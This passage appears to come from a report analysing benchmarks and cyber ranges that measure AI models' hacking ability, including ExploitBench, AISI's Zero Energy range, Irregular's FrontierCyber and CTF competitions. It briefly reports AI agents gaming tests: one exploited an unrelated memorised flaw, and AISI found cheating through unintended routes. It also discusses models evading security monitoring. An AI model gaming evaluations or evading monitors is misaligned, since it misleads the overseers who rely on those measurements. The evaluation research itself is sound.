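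The May and September scores aren't directly comparable because OpenAI used an updated version with 869 tasks, cut off internet access, and capped the model's output rather than its time. The set-up can greatly affect scores on this benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 13.4% in the original experiment but 25.95% in OpenAI's June announcement, where GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5%. Astra's score is only about three points above that 39.5%, OpenAI's previous best result.

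### ExploitBench's four months

In the first runs, from May 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of the 16 steps (62%) and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 (34%). These averages come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*. In September, OpenAI reported 70% for Claude Opus 5, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

Astra's system card confirms the perfect score, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, but the set-up had changed since May. The May averages include "nudges", messages that urge an agent to submit its work or keep going. In Lee and Brumley's design the test software sends these messages, though the magazine calls them human hints. Lee and Brumley allowed 300 turns and pooled the steps reached in three runs. OpenAI pooled five attempts on its own infrastructure and slightly changed the scoring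 to match the public leaderboard. OpenAI says the changes raised scores a little.

As with pass@k, one success in the five attempts earns full credit. A model that succeeded in 56% of its attempts on each task would therefore have an even chance of earning full credit on all 41.

Astra's score may also partly reflect its memory of published flaws. OpenAI describes a task in which the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and used that to achieve code execution. ExploitGym's judge is meant to reject such a run, but ExploitBench checks only what the agent's code achieves. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley works, also released the benchmark with environments for training models in the same skill. There is no evidence that OpenAI used them, but a benchmark released with training environments will probably saturate sooner.

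OpenAI built a replacement set of 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%. The fall from 100% to 39.0% is weaker evidence of contamination than it looks, because the two figures probably measure different things. An agent earns 2 of the 16 steps, or 12.5%, just by reaching the faulty code, which nearly every model did in May. Sol's 5.5% is therefore almost certainly a rate of code execution, not a ladder score. It also can't be a pooled result, because pooled successes on 20 vulnerabilities come in multiples of 5%.

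If 39.0% is Astra's average success rate for a single attempt, and Astra was equally likely to succeed on every task, counting a task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds would raise the score to about 92%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the actual five-attempt score would be lower. The scoring could still account for much of the fall, and the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. The gap between Astra and Sol on the new set is more reliable than the fall, since both models were tested on the same vulnerabilities.

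### Whether ladders last longer than pass or fail

Lee and Brumley argue that a pass-or-fail score hides where a model gets stuck. Their results without nudges support this. The table shows on how many of the 41 vulnerabilities each model reached each tier of the ladder.

| Tier | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
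| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 5 |
| Gained controlled access inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Gained access beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eight of the nine models would have scored zero on a test that counted only code execution. ExploitBench's ladder of tiers avoids that floor effect, and it can remain useful for measuring weaker models after the best one has reached the top. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (November 2026) still uses these tiers and reports the share of runs that reach either of the top two.

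ExploitBench's scoring ladder did not delay saturation at the upper end. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but left about a third of the attainable tasks unsolved on ExploitGym, a pass-or-fail test from the same month. How soon frontier models saturate a benchmark depends more on its hardest tasks and on how many attempts the evaluators pool than on whether it uses a ladder. Scoring single attempts would have produced lower scores on ExploitBench, since Mythos Preview typically achieved code execution in two runs out of three on the flaws where it achieved it at all.

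The ladder provides some evidence about the known limitations. Nudges raised the number of vulnerabilities on which GPT-5.5 reached the third tier from 13 to 22, so some of its failures came from stopping too early. Nudges didn't help it reach the next tier (two vulnerabilities without them, one with them), which suggests that it lacked the skill. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it usually needed between 110 and 200 turns, whereas early agents solved short CTF tasks in one or two.

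ExploitGym's six-hour runs support the same conclusion. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. The timing of these solves is better evidence of sustained planning than either model's total score. It is weaker evidence of the ability to recover in a real attack, because an ExploitGym agent can reset the target after a failed attempt.

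## Simulated networks: The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy

Most CTF challenges and exploit benchmarks give an agent a single program or machine to attack. AISI built its cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry a plan through an attack on a whole network and recover when one of many linked steps fails. AISI started in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window, then moved to CTF challenges, making its tests harder as models improved. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* gives a similar reason for testing whole scenarios instead of separate tasks.

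The tradeoff is that ranges provide less breadth. In spring 2026, AISI had only two ranges, compared with 95 tasks in its narrow suite. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute says it often has little time with a model before release, which is a bigger problem for tests that take many hours per run.

| Range | What it simulates | Size | First completed by |
|---|---|---|---|
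| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial site with ordinary IT systems | 7 steps | A newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | The hardened network of a research company | No planned steps | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reported in December 2026 |

### The Last Ones: half the steps, then the whole attack

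In The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to the network and has to explore it, move between machines and finally take it over.

| Model | Completed runs | Average steps, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from one point in its training. AISI takes the newer checkpoint's results as a sign that capabilities can jump without a new model release. The difference between three and six completed runs is weak evidence for this, because a gap of three or more would appear in about a quarter of comparisons even if both checkpoints had the same true success rate of 45%. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never did, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

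Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, though possibly none of its ten runs ended near that point. The three completed runs contributed 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. That is a little past halfway and slightly further than Opus 4.6's average run.

The averages were still rising at the cap of 100 million tokens, so they are lower bounds. They are also less certain for several older models, for which AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. AISI tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only up to 10 million tokens, so any comparison going back to GPT-4o has to use that smaller budget, which limits newer models the most.

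AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. A different estimate would change the range's position on the difficulty scale but not any model's result. For example, if experts estimated 14 hours, the attack would be about half a doubling shorter (log₂(20/14) = 0.51). At AISI's February doubling time of 4.7 months, that difference equals about 2.4 months of progress.

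At either length, The Last Ones takes longer than any task in the narrow suite, and Mythos Preview sometimes failed it but did not fail the suite's longest tasks. AISI doesn't calculate time horizons from its ranges because two ranges are too few. Twenty hours is also not long for an attack, since Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* puts a full offensive operation at weeks or months of guided effort by an expert.

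### Average steps and completed attacks

The same progress can look very different in the two columns of results. Suppose an agent completes each step with probability q, including any retries, and the run ends at the first step it fails. Its chance of finishing all 32 steps is q³², and the average number of steps it completes is q(1 − q³²) / (1 − q).

| Success per step | Average steps, of 32 | Completed runs |
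|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |
| 99.9% | 31.5 | 97% |

For weak models, the average number of steps completed is a better measure than the number of completed attacks. An agent with a 90% chance of success at each step gets more than twice as far on average as one with an 80% chance, but ten runs of either would probably end without a completed attack, so an evaluator who counted only completions would report no progress.

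For stronger models, the share of completed runs changes faster than the average number of steps completed. When the success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, the average number of steps nearly doubles, while the share of completed runs almost quadruples. Someone who plotted only completed runs might report a sudden leap, even though the agent had become only slightly more reliable at each step. Both measures level off near their maximum values.

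The formula treats all steps as equally hard, which they surely aren't. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 97.6% per step, from which the formula predicts that the model would complete 46% of its runs. It actually completed 30%. Opus 4.6 completed none, compared with a prediction of about 21%. With ten runs each, both shortfalls could be due to chance, but they would also occur if some of the later steps were harder than the early ones.

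Uneven steps also make the average number of steps completed hard to interpret. Completing 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones may not be half the work, since one step may take a person ten minutes and another three hours. Nor are those steps comparable to the steps in Cooling Tower, which has only seven. Completion of the whole network is easier to interpret, although a real attacker who stopped at step 22 of 32 might already have done serious damage.

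### Cooling Tower's untested industrial part

Cooling Tower is AISI's range for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show a weakness in attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections.

In a chain of steps, an early failure hides what the agent could have done later. If one model got through the IT sections in one run out of ten and never failed in the industrial ones, and another had the opposite strengths, both would complete 10% of their runs, and each would have a 35% chance of completing none in ten. Their scores would not show which was good at industrial systems.

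In May, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so it can handle the industrial sections at least some of the time. It may not be better at them than the earlier version, which might have managed them too if it had got that far. The whole improvement could be in ordinary IT skills.

### Zero Energy and the forecast for 2026

After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI warned in April that ranges without defenses would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models. It announced plans for ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and real-time incident response. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) presents results on the hardest range it has built since.

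Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, automated protection on its machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI told the models only their goal, which was to obtain the hash (a scrambled form) of the research section administrator's password. This hash served as the flag.

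| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Excluding that run makes little difference. With eleven successes in eleven runs, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true success rate is 76%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower the bound to 66%.

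Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest run. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* dates the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to November 10–13, shortly before the model's release. If AISI finished the range just before those tests, it started around June and was still building when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so the range may have been obsolete before it was ready.

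AISI kept raising its predictions during 2026, but progress was still faster than predicted, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, an article on the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare.

### A range that nobody knew how to solve

The designers of The Last Ones planted a route through it, so they knew that a perfect solver could score 100%. They planted none in Zero Energy. Diario TI, relaying another outlet's summary, reports that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal. Before the Astra runs, the highest attainable score could therefore have been zero. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone would have been equally consistent with an impossible range and a weak model.

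Because Zero Energy has no planted route, a success there can also show more about planning. On a range with a planted route, an agent can get far by recognizing familiar weaknesses one after another. In Zero Energy, AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, combine findings from several systems and repair their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges, but those ranges may not have required it, so its absence doesn't prove that older models were incapable of it. Sol's failures on Zero Energy are better evidence of inability, though they don't show whether Sol lacked a plan or a particular skill.

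The models almost always succeed in runs of 15 or 40 hours, which would be unlikely if they lost track of their plans or couldn't recover from errors. This is the strongest sign from AISI's ranges that those two limitations have faded, and it doesn't depend on picking the best of many attempts. However, it comes from one network and two closely related models.

### The router error and the missing security team

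AISI meant the models to start outside the protected part of the network, but an error in the range's router let them reach internal systems from their starting machine. They still had no passwords. AISI calls this "a position of assumed compromise" in a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

The results therefore don't show that either model could have broken in from outside. They are still comparable with results on The Last Ones, where agents also start with access to the network. The error is unlikely to explain the gap between Sol and the Astra models, provided Sol ran on the same version of the range. However, an agent had to notice the opening before it could use it. If Sol missed it, part of the gap reflects a hacking skill, finding an unintended way in.

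Unintended routes are a general problem for such tests. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Evaluators can compare a run with the planned route when a range has one, but if any route counts, they have to read the records to learn whether the agent defeated the network's defenses or exploited a fault in the test.

Other features of the set-up made Zero Energy easier or harder than a real hardened network. The conditions below come from Help Net Security and Mathur, and the right-hand column is a judgment about their likely effect.

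| Condition | Likely effect on difficulty |
|---|---|
| Internal systems reachable from the start | Easier |
| No security team or other response to incidents | Easier |
| A Windows feature that protects login secrets switched off for technical reasons | Easier |
| Security updates from before September 2026 | Easier |
| No internet access for the agent | Harder |
| No real users and no neglected old systems | Harder, since both create openings |
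| Small network without cloud services | Unclear |

The internet restriction also differs from AISI's earlier practice. In a report on an incident during another cyber test, AISI calls internet access standard in its testing. The Astra models could not look up published techniques during a run, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training or could work out.

None of the three ranges tests whether an AI attacker is easy to detect, and this is where the lack of a security team matters most. Zero Energy's automated protection could block some actions, but nobody investigated alerts or shut the agent out. Of the defenses AISI had announced in April, this range included protection on individual machines but not incident response. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* likewise recommends that evaluators add active defenders.

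In a median run, a hypothetical defender had 15 hours to react to GPT-6.2 Astra and almost two days to react to GPT-6 Astra. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects such attacks to be detectable, but says this helps only if defenders respond in time. He also points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. However, he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

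Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found no successful attacks by that model on fully hardened targets. Irregular used different targets, so the two findings can both be correct, which is another reason not to read too much into the word "hardened".

### Two points and no rate

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, succeeded on Zero Energy in none of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in all of its completed runs. Astra is therefore much better at the task, but these results can't show how much better, because one is the lowest possible score and the other is the highest.

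The smallest gain consistent with the results depends on how many attempts Sol made. If it failed all of twelve attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%. GPT-6 Astra's could be as low as 76%. The smallest gain that fits these bounds is about 2.4 units on the log-odds scale. If the true rates were 1% and 99%, the gain would be 9.2 units. The gain has no upper limit, because true rates of exactly 0% and 100% are also possible. With a range this wide, dividing the gain by two months does not give a useful rate of progress.

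The two results also can't show whether the ability to solve Zero Energy grew steadily between July and September or a single new skill removed the one obstacle that stopped Sol. Repeating the runs would narrow the bounds on each model's success rate but wouldn't answer this question, because twelve runs on one network are still a single task. A count of completed steps might have shown how close Sol came, but the range has no planned route and therefore no fixed list of steps to count.

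The Last Ones was more useful during the spring. Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten runs, Mythos Preview completed three, and the newer checkpoint completed six. The average number of steps completed had separated weaker models before any of them finished. This was partly luck, because the range's difficulty happened to match the ability of models released within a few months of each other.

The two Astra models still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 64% less time than GPT-6 Astra's and cost 61% less. But its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of its median time, and cost about $50. Runs of the same model can therefore differ in time as much as the two medians do. Running time also depends on the speed of the provider's servers. Sol can't be ranked on either measure because it never finished.

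A lower token limit would bring the success rate below the ceiling. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a cap of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its runs before they succeeded. As with AISI's capped time horizons, the score would depend partly on how efficiently the model uses tokens.

To measure a rate, evaluators need several ranges of graded difficulty. If the ranges were spaced two units apart on the log-odds scale, the best model would always be within one unit of some range and would succeed there between 27% and 73% of the time. AISI has built a series of ranges since April, and it plans two starting positions for the next version of Zero Energy, one outside the network and one inside. The inside start will show what a model can do after a break-in even if it never manages one, which Cooling Tower's early score of zero could not show. Running the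 models is cheap compared with building the network, which took five months. At the median cost, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000 in tokens.

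## FrontierCyber and live competitions: tests with new targets

FrontierCyber applies the idea behind Zero Energy, a target with no planned route, to products already in use. Irregular released version 1.0 in June 2026 after six months of work, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*. Models attack current phones, databases and hosted services in which nobody has planted a flaw. Hacking competitions also offer new targets, because organizers write new puzzles for each event. A model is unlikely to have seen the answers to either in training. However, nobody has measured a new target's difficulty beforehand, so a rising score is harder to interpret.

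### How FrontierCyber turns products into tasks

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* defines each task by an environment, an objective and a configuration. The environment is the system under attack, such as a physical phone or a PostgreSQL database. The objective is a result, such as reading the phone's contacts. The configuration sets the agent's starting position, tools, information and budget. In one task, the agent has to build a website that runs the agent's code on the computer of anyone who opens it. In another, the agent can reach a phone only by sending a text message, and one model tried to use the message to activate the phone's voice assistant.

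Full success still means recovering a hidden flag or similar secret value, but Irregular also records partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone whose browser has no legitimate way to list the installed apps. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably bypassed the browser's restrictions, even if it never reaches the objective. Experts review less clear cases.

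Someone who plants a flaw knows roughly how hard it is to exploit. Without a planted flaw, Irregular has to predict the difficulty before any model runs. It considers the programming language, how much of the code the agent can see, how often people have found flaws in the product, how many steps an attack would probably take and how strong the defenses are. It then rates the task Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. After the runs, it compares these predictions with the models' results.

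The difficulty of attacking a real product also changes over time. An update can fix the only exploitable flaw, and a published report can reveal a flaw that the AI was supposed to discover. Irregular therefore ties each score to a snapshot, a dated record of the tasks, software versions and scoring rules. Even on the same snapshot, runs from June and September are not comparable, because flaws may have become public in between.

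A task can change within a few hours. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a run in which the model had to break out of a restricted environment for running code. The software's developers had added a fix to their code 55 minutes before the run began. The model noticed the fix, suspected that the installed version still had the flaw, and captured the flag five hours after the fix appeared. If the run had started an hour earlier, the model would not have had this clue at the start.

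### Hard tasks that were no harder

In September 2026, Irregular compared two OpenAI models on the same snapshot. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The last column shows the difference in log-odds.

| Predicted band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
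| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | Undefined |
| All tasks | 15% | 38% | 1.2 |

Sol's success rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard, and Astra did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, whereas success would fall from Easy to Hard if the bands ranked tasks by difficulty. These reversals are too small to prove that the Hard tasks were easier. A split of 43 Easy, 107 Medium and 69 Hard tasks would fit the percentages and totals, and with bands of that size, Astra's nine-point difference between Medium and Hard has a standard error of about 7 points. The results therefore provide no evidence that Hard tasks were harder than Medium ones or, for Sol, that either was harder than Easy.

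Astra's lead over Sol was more than twice as large in the Easy band as in the Medium and Hard bands. The Easy tasks may have been similar in difficulty, slightly too hard for Sol to solve reliably but not for Astra. The Medium and Hard bands may have contained more tasks that both models or neither could solve, which would make the average rise less from Sol to Astra. Irregular also includes some older software versions with known flaws, so a band can test both finding new flaws and exploiting known ones.

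Astra solved about four in ten Hard tasks, but saying that "models now solve Hard tasks" would imply a progression from easier tasks to harder ones that these results don't show. Sol was already solving Hard tasks as often as Easy ones. Describing what a model did is more informative than naming the difficulty band. For example, Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for this task, so the attack would not have taken over an ordinary browser.

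Evaluators could instead rank the tasks by how often models solve them, which would put the bands in order. But they would need to use one group of models to rank the tasks and another to take the test. If they used the same models for both, the hardest band would consist of the tasks those models had failed, so their low scores on it would be guaranteed.

Because there are only seven Elite tasks, a model could fail all of them by chance even if they were no harder than the Hard tasks. In that case, Sol would fail all seven about 27% of the time and Astra about 3% of the time, assuming the tasks are independent. Astra's score of zero is therefore some evidence that Elite tasks are harder, while Sol's is very weak evidence.

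Any unsolved task in FrontierCyber, including the Elite ones, may have no solution, because nobody planted a vulnerability for solvers to find. The highest achievable score could be anywhere from 38%, which Astra reached, to 100%.

### One model's scores in July and September

Irregular had already tested Sol in July 2026, and OpenAI published the counts for each band in the model's system card.

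| Predicted band | Sol in July | Sol in September |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 44 (11%) | 14% |
| Medium | 10 of 77 (13%) | 15% |
| Hard | 4 of 67 (6%) | 17% |
| Elite | 0 of 9 | 0 of 7 |
| All tasks | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) |

Sol's success rate on Hard tasks nearly tripled in two months, a rise of 1.2 in log-odds. That is about as large as Astra's lead over Sol on Hard tasks in September. Comparing Sol's July score of 6% with Astra's September score of 39% would give a gain of 2.3, twice the gain from comparing both models' September scores.

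Several things could have caused the rise. The task list had changed, some flaws may have become public, and Irregular may have improved its harness. Luck could also have contributed, since Sol solved only four Hard tasks in July, but the rise is about two standard errors, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

Evaluators can still follow progress across snapshots if they rerun an older model each time. In July, GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205 tasks, and Sol was 0.63 ahead of it in log-odds. In September, Astra was 1.24 ahead of Sol. Adding the two gains puts Astra about 1.9 ahead of GPT-5.5, although the two models never ran on the same snapshot. However, this also combines the errors in both gains. The July gain has a standard error of about 0.4 because GPT-5.5 solved so few tasks, so even Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

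### Whole attacks in CyScenarioBench

FrontierCyber mainly tests whether a model can find a way into a product, while Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether it can carry out a whole attack on a simulated organization. Irregular starts from real incidents and works out which decisions the attackers made and what each step required. It arranges these in an attack tree, a diagram of possible routes to the goal, and builds a new private environment around it. The agent may have to extract a password from a meeting recording, deceive a simulated employee or deal with monitoring tools that respond to its actions.

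The results below come from Irregular and OpenAI, except for Claude Mythos 5's score, which Doroshenko listed in a June newsletter as the best among nine models.

| Model and test date | Average success | Scenarios solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, by June 2026 | 36.7% | – |
| GPT-5.5, by July 2026 | About 25% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 28% | 7 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, September 2026 | 27% | 6 of 10 |
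| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 59% | 9 of 10 |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, reportedly scored 0%, but that figure is poorly documented. Even if it is right, the rise from 0% to 59% doesn't show the rate of progress, because a score of 0% doesn't show how far the model was from scoring above zero.

Sol's average barely changed between July and September, even though the number of scenarios fell from 11 to 10. This stability is an advantage of simulated targets, which don't change when a software company releases an update. It makes Astra's rise to 59% easier to interpret than the changes in FrontierCyber scores between those months.

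How close Astra is to the ceiling depends on the measure. It has solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, which leaves almost no room for improvement by that count. Its average success rate, however, is 59%, which leaves 41 points. Even on the nine scenarios it has solved, it succeeded in only about 66% of its attempts.

In July, Irregular reported that Sol performed worse when a task required sustained, coherent reasoning or quick decisions under time pressure. Astra's average was more than double Sol's on scenarios built to expose such weaknesses, which is good evidence that the weaknesses have lessened. As with AISI's simulated networks, however, the average doesn't show whether the gain came from better planning or better technical skill. Irregular also acknowledges that it can only roughly measure how errors gradually build up in a long attack.

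### Two finished skills and one that stayed put

Irregular's Atomic Challenges are short, private tasks with a single objective. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on the hardest group stayed near zero until mid-2025 and then rose to about 60% by late fall. Each figure is an average across the best models available at the time, and the harnesses also changed over the period. Irregular attributes the jump to better reasoning, training data and tools.

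The size of that jump is unclear because it started near the floor. The rise to 60% was 4.3 units in log-odds if "near zero" meant 2%, but 7.3 if it meant 0.1%.

By 2026, Irregular was reporting the medium and hard challenges in three domains: attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evading security and monitoring tools. The bottom row gives each domain equal weight.

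| Domain | Sol in July | Sol in September | Astra in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| Average of the three | 82% | 77% | 84% |

Almost all of the September average's rise from 77% to 84% comes from the first two domains, which are both now at 100%. Evasion changed by one point, less than the five-point difference between Sol's own evasion scores in July and September. The average can now rise only if evasion improves. Otherwise it will stay at 84%, and someone who sees only that figure might conclude that hacking ability in general has stalled.

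In July, Irregular found that both GPT-5.5 and Sol solved all 22 Atomic challenges at least once. In September, Astra solved only 20. It averaged 100% in the other two domains, so both unsolved challenges must be about evasion. Its evasion average was still 52%, so it must have succeeded in well over half of its attempts at the remaining evasion challenges. Astra may therefore be more reliable than the earlier models at some ways of avoiding detection and worse at others, which the average doesn't show.

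If the challenges stayed the same, broken tasks probably don't explain the low evasion scores, because the older models had already solved every challenge. Models thus appear to have plenty of room to improve at evasion, where they succeed about half the time.

### Competitions as a test without leaked answers

In competitions, AI agents and people face new puzzles at the same time. Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven security competitions in 2025. Two were defensive, and in the other five, teams had to solve hacking challenges.

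| Competition in 2025 | Challenges solved | Place |
|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF, March | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| Hack The Box's AI vs Human CTF Challenge, March | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| PlaidCTF, April | None | – |
| DEF CON CTF Qualifier, April | None | – |
| Airbnb's invitation-only competition, June | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

Because the puzzles were new, Claude could not have memorized their answers. PicoCTF is especially useful because InterCode-CTF, on which Palisade Research had reached 95%, consists of older puzzles from the same platform. Claude solved 78% of the new PicoCTF puzzles. The 17-point gap doesn't measure memorization, since the model and harness were different and some of the new puzzles were at expert level. But Claude's result shows that models of the time could solve most new puzzles of this kind.

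This protection lasts only for the event itself. Participants usually publish their solutions afterward, which turns an old competition into an ordinary public benchmark.

The mix of puzzles also changes from one event to the next. Claude solved 95% of the challenges at Hack The Box in mid-March but none at PlaidCTF three weeks later, where about 70% of the human teams also scored nothing. An average of a near-ceiling score and a floor score would depend almost entirely on which events Anthropic had chosen to enter.

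Later in 2025, Palisade Research entered GPT-5 in elite competitions. It finished 25th in one of the year's hardest events, ahead of 93% of the human field. That is far better than Claude's two zeros in April, but the model, the puzzles and the opponents had all changed, so the comparison doesn't show how fast models improved. Placement is also a rough measure of skill. The teams ranked third and seventh in the world finished 24th and 26th, which their usual rankings suggest was well below their best.

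### Four AI teams with the same score

Competitions also have ceilings. Palisade organized the AI side of Hack The Box's March 2025 event, where four AI teams each solved 19 of the 20 challenges. No AI team solved the remaining one, and only about 14% of the human teams did. Speed determined the ranking of the four tied teams.

Claude was one of the four. Anthropic reports that the researcher responsible was moving to a new apartment and started the agent 32 minutes late. Claude finished fourth among the eight AI teams and 30th overall. If it had started on time, it would have finished first among the AI teams and 22nd overall. Its rank among them therefore depended more on when a person started the program than on which model was better at hacking.

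At NeuroGrid, another Hack The Box competition, the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. The human team reached the ceiling, so its real lead may have been larger than four challenges. Comparing the best team on each side also favors the side with more entrants. In the March 2025 event, eight AI teams competed against 153 others. Even if both groups had the same spread of ability, the best of 153 teams would typically be 2.7 standard deviations above its group's average, while the best of eight would be 1.4 above.

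### Human help and a moving human standard

The amount of human help also varies, sometimes within a single event. During part of PicoCTF, an Anthropic researcher copied the puzzles into a chat window and discussed them with Claude. Progress was slowest in those periods and much faster once Claude could use standard hacking tools directly. In other entries, human help could raise the score, since people can choose the puzzles, restart a stalled agent or change its instructions. A team's final score doesn't show how much people helped.

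Long events can still show how an agent performs as the easy tasks run out. In Airbnb's competition, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and briefly held fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days, so the extra time helped it little with the harder challenges.

In one of the defensive competitions, a server played an aquarium animation whenever anyone logged in, and the text-based fish filled Claude's context window. The system summarized the session and passed the summary to a new copy of Claude, which no longer knew that it was trying to log in. This is a clear case of losing the plan, though it involved a 2025 model defending a network. The hacking competitions Claude entered had no live defenders, so, like Cybench, they did not test stealth.

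Comparisons between AI and people are harder to interpret when the people also use AI. In Hack The Box's team events, two teams finished every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and fifteen in 2026. If the events were similar, the jump to fifteen is unlikely to be chance. AI assistance could explain it, but so could easier challenges or a larger field.

AI use among the human teams would also lower the rank of an unchanged agent. Suppose an agent beats 90% of teams in 2024. By 2026, half of those beaten teams use the same agent and tie with it. The agent still solves as many challenges but beats only 45% of teams. Even an agent that had improved could fall in rank this way, which would look like a decline in ability.

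## Epoch's cyber index: joining old and new benchmarks

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym and 17.5% on the newer ExploitGym, which is harder. A chart of the best score that switched from CyberGym to ExploitGym would show a sharp drop, even though the model had not become worse at hacking. Such switches are frequent. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says AI benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and ExploitBench did so in four months.

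Irregular's reruns of GPT-5.6 Sol made two versions of one test comparable by giving both versions results for the same model. In June 2026, Epoch AI published an index of hacking ability that uses this method to link many benchmarks.

### Two tests on one scale

Suppose an old test has difficulty 0 and its replacement has difficulty 4, on a scale where a model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty. One model has ability 2 and its successor has ability 4.

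| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model of ability 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Model of ability 4 | 98% | 50% |
| Gain | 10 points | 38 points |

The same improvement adds 10 points on one test and 38 on the other. If evaluators switch tests between the two models, the best published score falls from 88% to 50%, although the later model is better.

The two series become comparable if the earlier model takes both tests. Its log-odds are 2 on the old test and −2 on the new one, so the new test is 4 units harder. The later model then only has to take the new test. Its score of 50% puts its ability at 4, so the formula predicts a score of 98% on the old test.

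A shared model that scores near the ceiling links two tests poorly. With 40 tasks in each test, the estimated distance between the tests has a standard error of about 0.7 units if the earlier model takes both. If only the later model takes both, the error is about 1.2, because ability is hard to estimate from a score of 98%. Four shared models like the earlier one would reduce the error to 0.35.

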